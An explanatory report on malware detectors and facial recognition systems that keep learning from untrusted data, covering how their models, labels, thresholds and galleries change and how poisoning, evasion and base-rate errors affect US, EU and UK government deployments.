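# Security systems that keep learning from untrusted data: malware detection and facial recognition

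## What it means for a security system to keep learning

A malware detector examines files on a computer and tries to stop the malicious ones. A facial recognition system compares a picture of a face with stored pictures and reports whether any of them probably shows the same person. Governments use malware detectors to protect their networks, and facial recognition at borders, in police work and at the entrances to guarded buildings. Most current versions of both use machine learning. Engineers feed a large number of examples to an algorithm, which produces a formula (the model) for telling malware from harmless files, or one person's face from another's. They no longer write out by hand what malware looks like or what makes two faces alike.

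Malware detectors and facial recognition systems keep learning from new data after they are installed because the things they must recognize change. Criminals write new programs to evade detection, and people age, grow beards and buy new glasses. A good deal of the new data is untrusted, meaning that the operator cannot vouch for its source or its label (the verdict attached to an example, such as malicious or harmless). Some of it comes from the people the system is meant to catch.

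### From a file or a face to a decision

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3.2 million files, along with detectors trained on it. To check an ordinary Windows program that arrives by email with one of its detectors, software first records the file's size, how random its bytes look, whether it contains any of 76 telltale strings or patterns, what its header declares about its layout, and whether it carries a digital signature. These measurements, called features, form a list of 2,568 numbers. The model, in this case 500 small decision trees, turns the list into a single score. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the product blocks any file that scores above it.

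The labels behind that model came from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues labeled a file malicious if at least five products with no known business ties flagged it, and harmless if none did on a rescan 30 days or more after the file first appeared. They discarded the unclear cases. The detector therefore learned from the combined verdicts of other detectors, which arrive late. For 6,315 files, no product raised a flag at first, but enough did later for the files to be labeled malicious.

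Facial recognition follows similar steps. Software finds the face in the camera image, and a neural network turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that images of the same person lie close together. For each enrolled person, the system already stores a template made up of one or more embeddings. The score measures how close the new embedding is to a template. A passport gate compares the traveller only with the template of the person they claim to be, while a police search compares the face with the templates of everyone enrolled, a set called the gallery. A score above the threshold opens the gate or shows an officer a name.

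A malware detector usually needs a new model or a new entry on a list to recognise a new kind of malware, whereas a facial recognition system needs only a new record to recognise a new person, with no change to its neural network.

### False alarms when the real thing is rare

A false positive is a harmless file that the detector flags, or a stranger whose face matches somebody in the gallery. A false negative is malware that the detector misses, or an enrolled person whom the system fails to match. Raising the threshold for a detection or match reduces false positives but risks more false negatives. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that counts how many groups of suspicious behaviours a program shows. It flags programs that show more than six groups, and a language model then reviews those that show one to six.

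Error rates alone can badly mislead. The main model of Joyce and colleagues catches 94.48% of malware when its threshold lets it wrongly flag 1% of harmless files. Half of their test files are malicious, so about 99 alarms in 100 are correct. In an office, a plausible figure might be one malicious file in 1,000. Out of a million files there, the same detector would catch about 945 malicious files and wrongly flag about 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9 alarms in 100 would be correct.

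| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Of 10,935 alarms, 945 are real, or about one in twelve. The detector's quality has not changed, but the base rate, the share of malicious files among all files, has.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only around 2% would be genuine, and he thought people would ignore the alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still lacked a clear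 idea of how low the false alarm rate has to be.

Commercial antivirus products meet much stricter standards for false positives than most research systems. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) reports that when researchers take false positives seriously, most of their studies reach rates between 1% and 0.1%. It contrasts this with a 2016 test in which antivirus products raised fewer than 20 false alarms on over a million files, though the testers did not publish the details of the test set. If an attacker could raise a product's rate from 20 false alarms per million files to 1,000 per million (0.1%), overall accuracy would barely change, but customers would get fifty times as many false alarms.

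Face searches have a version of this problem, because a wrong match becomes more likely as the gallery grows, even if the model and threshold stay the same. Suppose a comparison between two strangers wrongly passes the threshold once in a million times, and the errors are independent. A search against 10,000 people then produces a wrong match about 1% of the time, and a search against 100,000 does so nearly 10% of the time.

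### Five things that can change

People often use "learns" to describe quite different events in a system. At least five things can change after installation, and they differ in who supplies the data and how soon the change affects anyone.

| What changes | Who supplies the data | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers set in training that turn an input into a score | Customers' computers, other security companies, anyone who submits a file, and whoever labels the files | At the next input if the system learns online; otherwise after retraining and distribution |
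| Lists of known-bad items | Analysts and automated tools at the vendor, working from files they have received | Once the new list reaches the machine; no training needed |
| The threshold | The vendor or the operator, often in response to recent errors | At the next decision |
| A person's template | Whoever stood in front of the camera and scored as that person | At the next comparison with that template |
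| The gallery | The police force, passport office or employer that enrols people | At the next search |

The lists are the oldest of these. As Saul and colleagues describe it, analysts pick out a short run of bytes unique to a known piece of malware, and the product blocks any program that contains it. Such an entry is narrow, and the vendor can delete it if it turns out to be wrong. Weights are harder to correct because every file's score depends on them and one bad training example slightly changes many of them. The reliable way to remove its influence is to retrain without it. A corrupted template mostly harms one person or lets one impostor in. A threshold doesn't store individual examples, but a small change to it applies to every decision the system makes.

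The row on templates describes template update, in which a system adds newly captured images to a person's record. Some systems add an image because it matches the record, without separate proof of identity.

### Three ways for a model to change

In online learning the model updates continually as new data arrive. Narayanan, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive and Scalable Android Malware Detection through Online Learning*, built a detector for phone apps that works this way. It predicts whether an app is malicious, receives the true label, and adjusts its weights if the prediction was wrong or only narrowly right. With the label *y* counted as +1 for malicious and −1 for harmless, and the app's features written as *x*, the rule is:

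new weights = old weights + α · *y* · *x*, where α = (1 − *y* · score) / (sum of the squared features)

The quantity α is the smallest push that puts the app clearly on the correct side. Suppose "sends text messages" has weight 0.5 and "has a login screen" has weight −1. An app with both features scores −0.5, which counts as harmless. If the app is then labeled malicious, the rule gives α = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, the weights become 1.25 and −0.25, and the same app now scores exactly 1. The update also makes every other app that sends text messages or has a login screen look more suspicious, and it would do so even if the label were false.

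Periodic retraining means rebuilding the model at intervals from old and newly collected data. Saul and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for malware, in which experts label a selection of new samples, add them to the training set and train the model again. This is slow and expensive, but it leaves time for someone to inspect new samples before they influence the model.

Many customers run a copy of the model that never learns, and the vendor occasionally replaces it with a new one. To the customer, the system looks fixed between upgrades, but the vendor may have trained the replacement on files from thousands of strangers. A government buyer who is told "our model does not learn" therefore can't assume that strangers' files have no influence on it.

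### Going stale

Concept drift is change over time in the inputs that reach a detector, which makes an unchanged model less accurate. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, distinguish four forms. Sudden drift occurs when someone invents an entirely new attack. In gradual drift, new kinds of attack slowly replace old ones. In incremental drift, attackers make small edits that add up to a significant change only over a long period. Recurring concepts are attacks that disappear and later return, which causes difficulty if the system's operators have deleted the old examples to save space.

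Much of this drift is deliberate. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers upload drafts to public scanning services, read the results and rework the code until nothing flags it. In their own tests, a fixed model did noticeably worse after a year. Faces also change as people age, but that change isn't an attempt to evade recognition.

### Ways to attack a system that learns

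Evasion means altering an input so that an unchanged model scores it wrongly, as when a malware developer reworks a draft until it passes. Poisoning means corrupting what a system learns by supplying some of its training data. A backdoor is a planted flaw that lets chosen inputs through but leaves normal accuracy intact. The attacker gets examples with an unusual pattern into the training data, then puts the same pattern into the file that has to pass. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and later inputs. It also distinguishes attackers who can set the labels of their samples from those who cannot. Malware vendors normally assign the labels themselves, so an outsider often has to poison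 the data with correctly labelled files.

An attacker may want to get one bad item through, or to make the system block something good, such as a competitor's software or a particular person at a gate. A third aim is to cause enough errors that the staff stop trusting the system and switch it off. Because the events these systems look for are rare, this may not take many errors. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated the second and third aims against SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless, and a more focused attack kept chosen legitimate emails from reaching the victim. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) gradually poisoned the stored face templates of a simple self-updating system, and point out that such an attack can be used either to impersonate somebody or to lock that person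 out.

How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, such as when an attacker knows the features but not the weights. White-box tests mainly measure the worst case. Black-box access is stronger than it sounds, since Ceschin and colleagues describe attackers who collect a system's answers, train a copy on them, and then study the copy.

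*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), an early taxonomy from Berkeley, classifies attacks in three ways. The first is whether the attacker influences training ("causative") or only probes the finished learner ("exploratory"). The second is whether the attacker has a particular target or will accept any mistake. The third is whether the attack violates integrity, by letting intrusions through, or availability, by causing so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable.

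| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Get one chosen intrusion accepted | Make the system unusable for one person or service |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Get some intrusion accepted, no matter which | Make the whole learner unusable |
| Exploratory | Find an intrusion that already passes | Find inputs that the learner already gets wrong |

Poisoning and backdoor attacks are causative, while evasion is exploratory. Vassilev and colleagues keep the integrity and availability categories and add privacy, which covers attacks that extract information about the model or its training data.

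Barreno and colleagues left the question in their title open, but they identified the central difficulty. A learner that relies heavily on prior knowledge gives an attacker little room to influence it, but it is also less able to adapt. As it learns more from the data, "it becomes more vulnerable to attack." They advised that a learner ignore any data that might be tainted as an adversary gains more control over the data. For a malware detector, that could mean ignoring nearly all new data, which would leave it outdated. Accepting the new data gives outsiders some influence over the model. An operator can't easily separate honest changes from hostile ones, because a patient attacker will send samples that differ only slightly from last month's, and ordinary drift also produces small changes.

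## How governments came to depend on these systems

Over roughly twenty years, governments have made it difficult for their agencies to turn off a malware detector or a face search when they doubt its data. This makes it harder to choose between letting these systems adapt and keeping them hard to corrupt. Since 2021, US civilian agencies have been under orders to run software that watches their computers for attacks. The US border agency compares faces at every American airport that receives international flights, and in Europe a database of faces and fingerprints has replaced the passport stamp.

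### From signature lists to endpoint detection

Early antivirus products compared files with a list of signatures, which are short runs of bytes that identify known malware. According to FedTech's *Defense and Civilian Agencies Augment Endpoint Management with Machine Learning* (2025), the US Air Force still relied mostly on signatures until a few years ago. FedTech's owner, CDW, sells security software and has a commercial interest in favorable coverage of it.

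A signature helps only after somebody has found the malware, analysed it and sent out the signature. Vendors shortened the wait by moving part of the work to their own servers. The program on a customer's computer sends the server a description of an unfamiliar file, or the file itself, and a machine learning model there classifies it and sends back the result. This gives the vendor a steady supply of new files and lets each customer benefit from what the vendor has seen elsewhere. Bob Gourley, a former technology chief of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told FedTech that effective machine learning products reached the market about ten years earlier and that all the big vendors now use them.

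The Air Force's newer software monitors behaviour on computers, networks and cloud services. Scott Heitmann, the Air Force's technology chief, said the software had caught two boot loaders, programs that start before the security software does, within six months. A signature list would probably have missed them. The software also isolates suspicious email attachments before the recipient can open them.

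The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives civilian agencies a second layer of protection by running EINSTEIN, a set of sensors that monitor traffic on federal networks. According to CISA's undated public list of AI uses, the sensors produce terabytes of data a day. Analysts write detection alerts by hand and use ordinary commercial tools to connect related events, but CISA admits that this does not catch everything. It wants to use machine learning to refine the alerts and produce more of them, but it lists that work as being at the "initiation" stage.

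In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 directed the federal government to adopt endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on each computer, looks for attacks and can act against them. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies' spending, set out the details that October in memorandum M-22-01, *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021). Agencies had 90 days to give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) access to their existing EDR systems or to discuss future ones with it, and 120 days to work with CISA to identify gaps in their coverage. The memorandum does not apply to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

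Young also told agencies to collect data from as many machines as possible and to budget for the software over its whole life, including updates and licences. CISA had to find a way to monitor whether the products detected common threats. An agency that had treated EDR as an optional purchase now had to fund it every year and share access to it with another agency.

In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Cybersecurity*, a review of the programme through which CISA has supplied security tools to agencies since 2012. The auditors found that CISA had not finished key work to support endpoint detection. They recommended that it connect every willing agency to its Persistent Access Capability, which gives CISA continuing access to agencies' endpoint tools. Officials at seven agencies also complained of poor data, which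 staff had to correct by hand.

On 9 June 2026 the programme's manager, Matt House, announced that CISA had finished helping agencies deploy EDR, MeriTalk reported. GAO's recommendation was still open in May, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, told GAO that it was still talking to agencies not yet connected. Both accounts can be true, because House was speaking of help with installing the software, while GAO's recommendation concerns CISA's access to it.

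### Threat reports from outsiders

EDR collects data from the government's own machines. CISA also takes information from outside through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which it set up as required by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Participants send indicators, which are machine-readable signs of an attack such as the address of a hostile server, and CISA passes them to other participants in real time.

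CISA can't vouch for everything it receives, so it attaches two judgments to help recipients decide what to act on first. The opinion value shows whether the assessing organisation's other sources support the indicator. The confidence score shows how sure the submitter is that the information is correct. CISA uses machine learning to help with both. A dishonest submitter can claim high confidence, so the opinion value protects recipients better, provided the supporting sources are independent of the submitter and of one another.

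CISA has to protect privacy when it passes submissions on, so a separate tool flags any that seem to contain names or similar personal data. An analyst then confirms or rejects the finding and removes the personal data if necessary. Privacy experts can review the work of both the tool and the analysts. CISA states that the system "learns from feedback from the analysts and Privacy experts."

By CISA's account, then, this is a working government system that keeps learning from data submitted by outsiders. The outsiders choose the text, but CISA's staff label it, so an attacker has less influence than in a system that takes both text and labels from outsiders. The feedback may still be skewed toward false alarms. Analysts see the submissions that the tool flags, so they can correct its false alarms every day, but they would learn of personal data it missed only through an audit or a complaint.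 A tool that learns mostly from its false alarms could gradually come to flag too little. CISA mentions continual audits but gives no error rates.

### The FBI's store of faces

Police forces had large collections of photographs long before they had software to search them. The FBI built its Next Generation Identification system about sixteen years ago to combine fingerprints, photographs and personal details. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) describes the system's face search as a service largely for state and local police. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and the system returns mugshots ranked by similarity. A trained person must then compare the faces, and police may not arrest anyone based on the search alone.

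The FBI is looking for new matching software and asked vendors for information in January 2025, December 2025 and again in 2026. The latest request lists 175 million face records and an average of 4,800 face searches a month, according to Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization*. Fingerprints are searched far more often, with 200 million records and more than 5.2 million searches a month. FedScoop's *FBI looks to beef up its biometric matching capabilities* reports that the whole system holds more than a billion records and that the contractor Leidos is modernising it under a $128 million order.

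With a gallery of this size, human review is essential. Suppose again that two strangers' faces pass the threshold once in a million comparisons. One search of 175 million records would return about 175 strangers. The FBI's actual error rate may be lower, and a search can return only the few closest faces, but even the closest may belong to the wrong person.

Vendors must also explain how they would move the records to their own software without losing any, and how they would find and repair faulty records during the move. Changing NGI's matching software is therefore a large project that affects the stored records of millions of people.

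### Faces at the American border

Congress asked for an automated record of foreigners' arrivals and departures well before facial recognition could supply one. The legal basis for the present system, DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), cites eight statutes that call for a biometric entry and exit system, the earliest from 1996. Officers began taking biometrics from some arriving travellers in 2004. Departures were harder to record because American airports and ports generally have no secure exit area where officers can inspect people. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) chose facial recognition largely because airlines can put a camera at a boarding gate without rebuilding anything.

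CBP's matching system, the Traveler Verification Service, uses the passenger list for each flight or voyage to gather photographs of the expected travellers from passport, visa and immigration applications and from earlier border inspections. It converts these into a gallery of templates. A camera then photographs each traveller, and the software converts the photograph into a template and compares it with that small gallery. On arrival by air, a match also brings up the traveller's file, so the officer no longer has to scan the passport to find it. If the software finds no match, an officer or airline employee checks the documents by hand.

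A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rule that took effect on 26 December 2025 lets Customs and Border Protection (CBP) photograph every noncitizen entering or leaving the United States, by any route. Biometric Update reported that CBP could previously run exit checks at no more than 15 airports and had to exempt people under 14 or over 79. DHS estimated a net cost of $587 million to $722 million for 2017 to 2029, depending on the discount rate, but could not quantify the security benefit.

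On 5 October 2026 CBP announced that it had checked the faces of more than a billion travellers. The system had detected more than 600,000 people who had overstayed and more than 2,300 impostors since 2018, according to Infobae's *Más de 1.000 millones de viajeros ya fueron verificados con reconocimiento facial* (2026). CBP puts the accuracy at above 98%. If this means that the software fails to match up to 2% of genuine travellers, staff would have to clear up to 20 million people by hand for every billion checks. Nearly all would be honest, since impostors are rare. The accuracy figure does not measure how many impostors pass undetected.

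Exit checks now run at 66 airports, and CBP has $673 million to extend the system, according to Biometric Update's *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11*. Land crossings are the main gap. *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit* (Kimery, 2026) reports on trials in which people walked out of the country past cameras from several suppliers.

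CBP now also lets some visa holders record their own departure across the southwest border. Once they are at least three miles past it, they send a selfie from a phone app, which also checks their location. The Traveler Verification Service compares the selfie with their record, as described in Biometric Update's *CBP adds mobile facial verification for departures across the US–Mexico border*. CBP deletes US citizens' border photographs within 12 hours but enrols noncitizens in a DHS database that keeps their photographs for up to 75 years. If the app's selfies go into that database too, it will contain pictures that people took of themselves with no officer present.

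### A phone app that uses the border system

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, has used CBP's matching systems on the street since 20 May 2025. Agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to CBP, which submits them to government matching systems and returns possible matches with names and other personal details.

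DHS's 2025 inventory of AI uses lists the Japanese company NEC as the supplier of the Mobile Fortify app. ICE agents rely on the app's matches, but CBP holds the contract and owns and operates the models. ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" them, and the app went into use before DHS had completed the risk checks listed in the inventory.

The app's task is also harder than that of a camera at a boarding gate, because it compares each face with far more records. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* describes searches of DHS collections that hold millions of records from passports, visas, criminal justice databases and other sources. At the same one-in-a-million error rate as before, a search against the 300 passengers of one flight would produce a wrong match about 0.03% of the time, while a search against ten million people would produce ten wrong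 matches on average.

In June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to offer a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Two weeks later, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described a DHS document with plans to give local police the technology federal immigration agents use. A town's police force could then make decisions with software it did not buy and has no contractual right to inspect.

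### Europe's borders and Britain's police

The European Union introduced its Entry/Exit System (EES) in stages from October 2025. It has been fully operational since 10 April 2026, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU border chaos* (2026). Border guards now record the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the EU instead of stamping their passports. By October 2026 the system had recorded nearly 230 million entries and exits at about 1,500 crossing points, and guards had refused entry to about 80,000 people, according to Politico figures cited in UA.News' *Commissioner Brunner calls for airport queues to be eliminated by Christmas*. The refusals include people turned away for any reason, so they don't measure how well the face matching works.

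Queues have been the main complaint, with airports and airlines reporting waits of up to five hours. Biometric Update's *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* sets out their October plan for reform, in which they also ask the EU to stop the system from creating duplicate profiles of the same traveller. A database of this kind can therefore accumulate bad records even when nobody is attacking it.

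Police in the United Kingdom use facial recognition in three ways. Live systems compare people passing a camera with a watchlist. Retrospective searches start from an existing picture, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The third way is a phone app that compares a person in front of an officer with around one million custody photographs, which about 100 officers in London have been testing since November 2026, according to LBC's *Facial recognition tech now on police phones*. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* adds that the app returns a possible match only above a set threshold, and that a trained officer must review it.

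London's Metropolitan Police credits live facial recognition with more than 3,000 arrests since 2024. Other forces report far fewer. Hampshire and Isle of Wight police scanned 406,001 faces in a year and made 26 arrests, about one for every 15,600 faces. Suffolk police scanned 82,590 faces in August 2026 and made four arrests, two of them during an operation in which the system raised no alert. These figures come from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*, and they suggest that policing outside London does not yet depend on live scanning. Essex Police stopped using it in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, and later said it was ready to resume.

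The UK government is expanding police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes an £11 million programme to triple the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales. The government also promises a specific law on the technology and an independent watchdog. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Home Office reports that crime there fell by 10.5% against the previous year, but that comparison can't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to the cameras.

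### What the documents reveal about learning

Official accounts of these systems give plenty of detail about how many people the systems check, but little about whether the software changes while in use.

| System | Changes that public accounts describe | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| EDR in US agencies | Software updates, in Young's memorandum | Whether vendors train models on agencies' data, and how often the models change |
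| EINSTEIN | New alerts that analysts write by hand; machine learning only planned | Whether the planned models will learn continually |
| CISA's personal-data detector | Learning from staff feedback | How the feedback changes the software, and how often |
| FBI face search | Replacement of the matching software; transfer of the records | Whether a vendor may use FBI searches to improve its product |
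| CBP's Traveler Verification Service | A new gallery for each flight or voyage | Whether CBP or its supplier adjusts the model or threshold with travellers' photographs |
| Mobile Fortify | None; DHS refers readers to CBP's own entry | The same questions as for CBP |
| EU Entry/Exit System | New records of travellers and crossings | Whether the matching software changes |
| UK police systems | New watchlists; a new retrospective algorithm from 2027 | Whether suppliers learn from police images |

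The gap matters most for EDR. Young described it as continuous monitoring combined with "rules-based" automated response and analysis, but the products that Gourley named as leaders in this field, from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, all use machine learning. The memorandum has no provision on how vendors train their models or where the training data come from. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official who now works for a large government contractor, told FedTech that even false alarms can help refine the algorithms. He did not explain whether this happens inside an agency or at the vendor, where one customer's data might influence the product that all the others use.

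The DHS rule describes new photographs and new galleries for CBP, but its executive summary does not mention retraining the matching model. Biometric Update suspects that CBP uses real encounters to adjust its systems. It points to inventory entries for "semi-supervised" traveller verification, and to others that it interprets as describing the use of operational data to assess and refine matching. DHS has not stated that it trains models this way. In machine learning, "semi-supervised" means trained on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples, but here it could mean only that an officer monitors several cameras. The entries justify asking CBP whether its model learns from encounters with travellers, but they are weak evidence that it does.

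British police forces have had the opposite problem. Their software stayed the same for too long, and forces that use an old model are left with its errors until somebody pays for a new one. The National Physical Laboratory found strong results for algorithms from NEC and Idemia but disproportionate differences between demographic groups for an ageing one from Cognitec, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The Home Office tested a replacement from Idemia in December 2025 and plans to offer it to forces in 2027.

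### Why agencies can't easily stop

The most obvious reason governments depend on these systems is the amount of work they do. Heitmann said that the Air Force's software closes about 1,500 security tickets a day, each of which used to take a person 30 minutes to an hour. That is 750 to 1,500 hours of work a day, or roughly 95 to 190 people on eight-hour shifts. If the Air Force stopped trusting the software, it would have to find those people or leave most of the tickets unread. Heitmann did not say how many tickets the software closed wrongly.

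Speed also increases dependence, because staff arrange their work around quick answers. The commander in charge of London's phone trial told LBC that the app identifies someone in about 25 seconds, while other means could take several hours. In computer security, Hayden said, a specialist usually isn't looking at an incident when the software detects it, so the software isolates the machine and begins to investigate on its own. A mistaken verdict therefore takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

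Legal duties keep the systems in place even when their results disappoint. An airport manager in Brussels can't abandon the EES, and Congress requires CBP to record departures, however difficult that proves. An American agency head who dislikes the current EDR product can replace it but must use one. British police forces have more freedom, since the Home Office is offering them vans and software but has not so far required them to scan anyone.

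Dependence on a few suppliers makes it harder to switch. NEC supplies CBP and, through it, ICE. NEC also took part in CBP's trial at the land border, and its equipment is in the van that Suffolk police borrowed from Bedfordshire. Trellix, another EDR vendor, claims customers in every cabinet-level agency and all three branches of the US government. Buying from established companies has advantages, and some of the FBI's conditions are sensible precautions, such as published test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a secure building in the United States for foreign companies' software work. But these conditions also reduce the number of companies that can bid. A fault at one supplier can then affect many agencies at once, as happened with a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024.

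The FBI expects its matching software to support what it calls a "24×7 no fail mission", with 99.95% availability, which allows a little over four hours of failure a year. If CBP's cameras or matching software fail at the border, airlines and officers go back to checking documents manually. They still record the traveller's departure, but without the biometric confirmation that the right person left, which the exit system was meant to provide.

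In Europe the fallback is already in regular use. The EU has allowed at least nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, to suspend biometric registration temporarily when queues grow too long. Macdonald (2026), in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, reported in August that authorities were switching the system off when too many passengers arrived, which meant they collected no biometrics from those passengers. The Belgian interior minister's office says the infrastructure at Brussels Airport can handle 500 to 600 passengers from outside the Schengen area an hour, but nearly 3,500 arrive between six and ten on a busy morning. Even at the higher rate, about 1,100 would still be waiting at ten o'clock. If guards suspend registration to clear the hall, a person without any technical skill can avoid leaving fingerprints by arriving on a busy morning.

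## How a malware detector learns from new samples

An agency that runs a malware detector depends on the vendor to keep it up to date. The vendor collects new files, extracts features from them, labels them, retrains the model, tests the new version and sends it to customers. The vendor then uses the new version to help choose which files to examine next. People outside the company can influence almost every step. Researchers study this loop by replaying it on collections of timestamped files, but this can't fully reproduce what happens inside a vendor.

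### Where the samples come from

New files reach a vendor from its customers' machines, from sharing services such as VirusTotal, and from other security companies. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of about 450,000 new malware samples a day at AV-TEST, a testing institute, and over a million files a day at VirusTotal. According to Saul and colleagues, Microsoft reported in 2025 that it was blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day. These figures count different things, but each is too large for analysts to check every file by hand. At ten minutes per file, AV-TEST's samples alone would take 75,000 hours of work a day.

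Anyone who can get a file onto a customer's computer can add to the samples collected from customers. VirusTotal accepts uploads from anyone, including malware developers testing their drafts. A feed from a partner also includes that partner's mistakes.

Harmless files are harder to share than malware because copyright often prevents people from distributing ordinary software. Saul and colleagues found malware from 2026 through MalwareBazaar, a public sharing site, but could not find a matching set of harmless programs. Without a good supply of current harmless software, a vendor can't tell how many false alarms its next model will raise.

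### Turning a file into features

Developers have a lot of control over their programs' features. Static features, which software extracts without running the program, are easy to change, since a malware developer can add code that does nothing. To collect behavioural features, the vendor runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does, such as which files it deletes and which settings it changes. Behaviour is harder to disguise because the malware still has to do its damage, but some malware detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there.

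Sandboxes are also slow. Saul and colleagues say some samples take five minutes or more. At five minutes each, a million files a day would keep about 3,500 sandboxes busy around the clock, so a vendor would have to reserve them for files that faster checks can't classify.

The vendor also has to decide whether the model may use features that didn't exist when it was first trained. In the phone-app experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, the first day's apps produced 13,655 features, and after 224 days the total had passed 1.6 million. A model that could use the new features had an error rate 3.3 percentage points lower than one restricted to the original list.

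### Labels that change and spread

Other companies have the most influence at the labeling step, because many training sets take their labels from antivirus verdicts on VirusTotal. The rules for turning those verdicts into a label vary. Ghiani and colleagues used two collections of Android apps, one that labels an app malicious if at least ten products flag it and another that requires only four. Both label an app harmless only if no product flags it, and discard everything in between. An app flagged by six products is therefore labeled malicious in the second collection and left out of the first.

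The verdicts also change over time. Almost 85% of the apps examined for *Maat* (2020), a method for labelling Android apps from VirusTotal reports, had at least one changed verdict between two scan dates, and 23.4% had at least three. Some changes correct earlier mistakes, especially missed malware. Others have nothing to do with the app. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compares reports from July to November 2019 for a small hand-checked set with ten malicious apps. In two cases, VirusTotal had removed from the report products that had correctly flagged the app. In another, the number of detections stayed the same only because one product switched its verdict to malicious while another switched to harmless. A label based on the number of detections can therefore change even when nobody has learned anything new about the file.

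Waiting gives better labels but leaves the model out of date. Joyce and colleagues waited 30 days, but malware developers work faster than that. In an older collection of 5,560 malicious Android apps, Narayanan and colleagues found that nearly 80% had a relative from the same malware family created on the same day. By the time a label has settled, the developer may already be working on the next batch of malware.

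Agreement between antivirus products is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they copy each other's labels. In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022), researchers rescanned 14,000 malware samples every day for over a year. They found five groups of products whose verdicts changed at similar times, and concluded that this copying was widespread in the industry.

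Suppose 70 products each wrongly flag a given harmless file 1% of the time, and a training set counts a file as malicious if at least five of them flag it. If the products make their mistakes independently, a harmless file gets the wrong label about 7 times in 10,000. If four of the products always copy a fifth, this rises to at least 100 in 10,000, because a mistake by the fifth is then enough to mislabel the file. Joyce and colleagues' rule about business ties guards against only some of this copying, because a company can copy a competitor it has no ties with.

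A wrong verdict can return as training data. Suppose a leading product wrongly flags a new installer and other products copy the verdict. The installer enters several companies' training sets as malware, and their retrained models start to flag similar installers. Those new verdicts appear on VirusTotal, where they look like independent confirmation. This can happen without an attack, but an attacker could exploit the same loop to corrupt the labels.

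### Retraining, testing and release

The vendor chooses which examples to train on, how long to keep old ones and where to set the threshold. Outsiders still influence the training indirectly, because they supplied the files and many of the labels.

Before release, the vendor can run the old and new versions on files whose labels it trusts and look at where they disagree. But if those labels come from the same antivirus verdicts as the training labels, a model that repeats the industry's mistakes will still score well. The vendor can then send the new version to a few machines before the rest. Customers' machines running the new version send back files it flags as suspicious or unfamiliar, and the cycle repeats.

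### How quickly an unchanged model gets worse

Saul and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on Windows files from September 2019 and earlier, then tested it on files from each of the next twelve months without retraining. Its F1 score fell from 97.5 to 91 out of 100. F1 is high only if the model catches a high share of malware and a high share of its alarms are correct. Most of the drop came late in the test period. For nine months the model missed less than 5% of malware from families it had seen in training, but by the end of the twelve months it was missing about 15%. The share of malware from entirely new families also rose, from about 3% in the first test month to 23% in July 2020.

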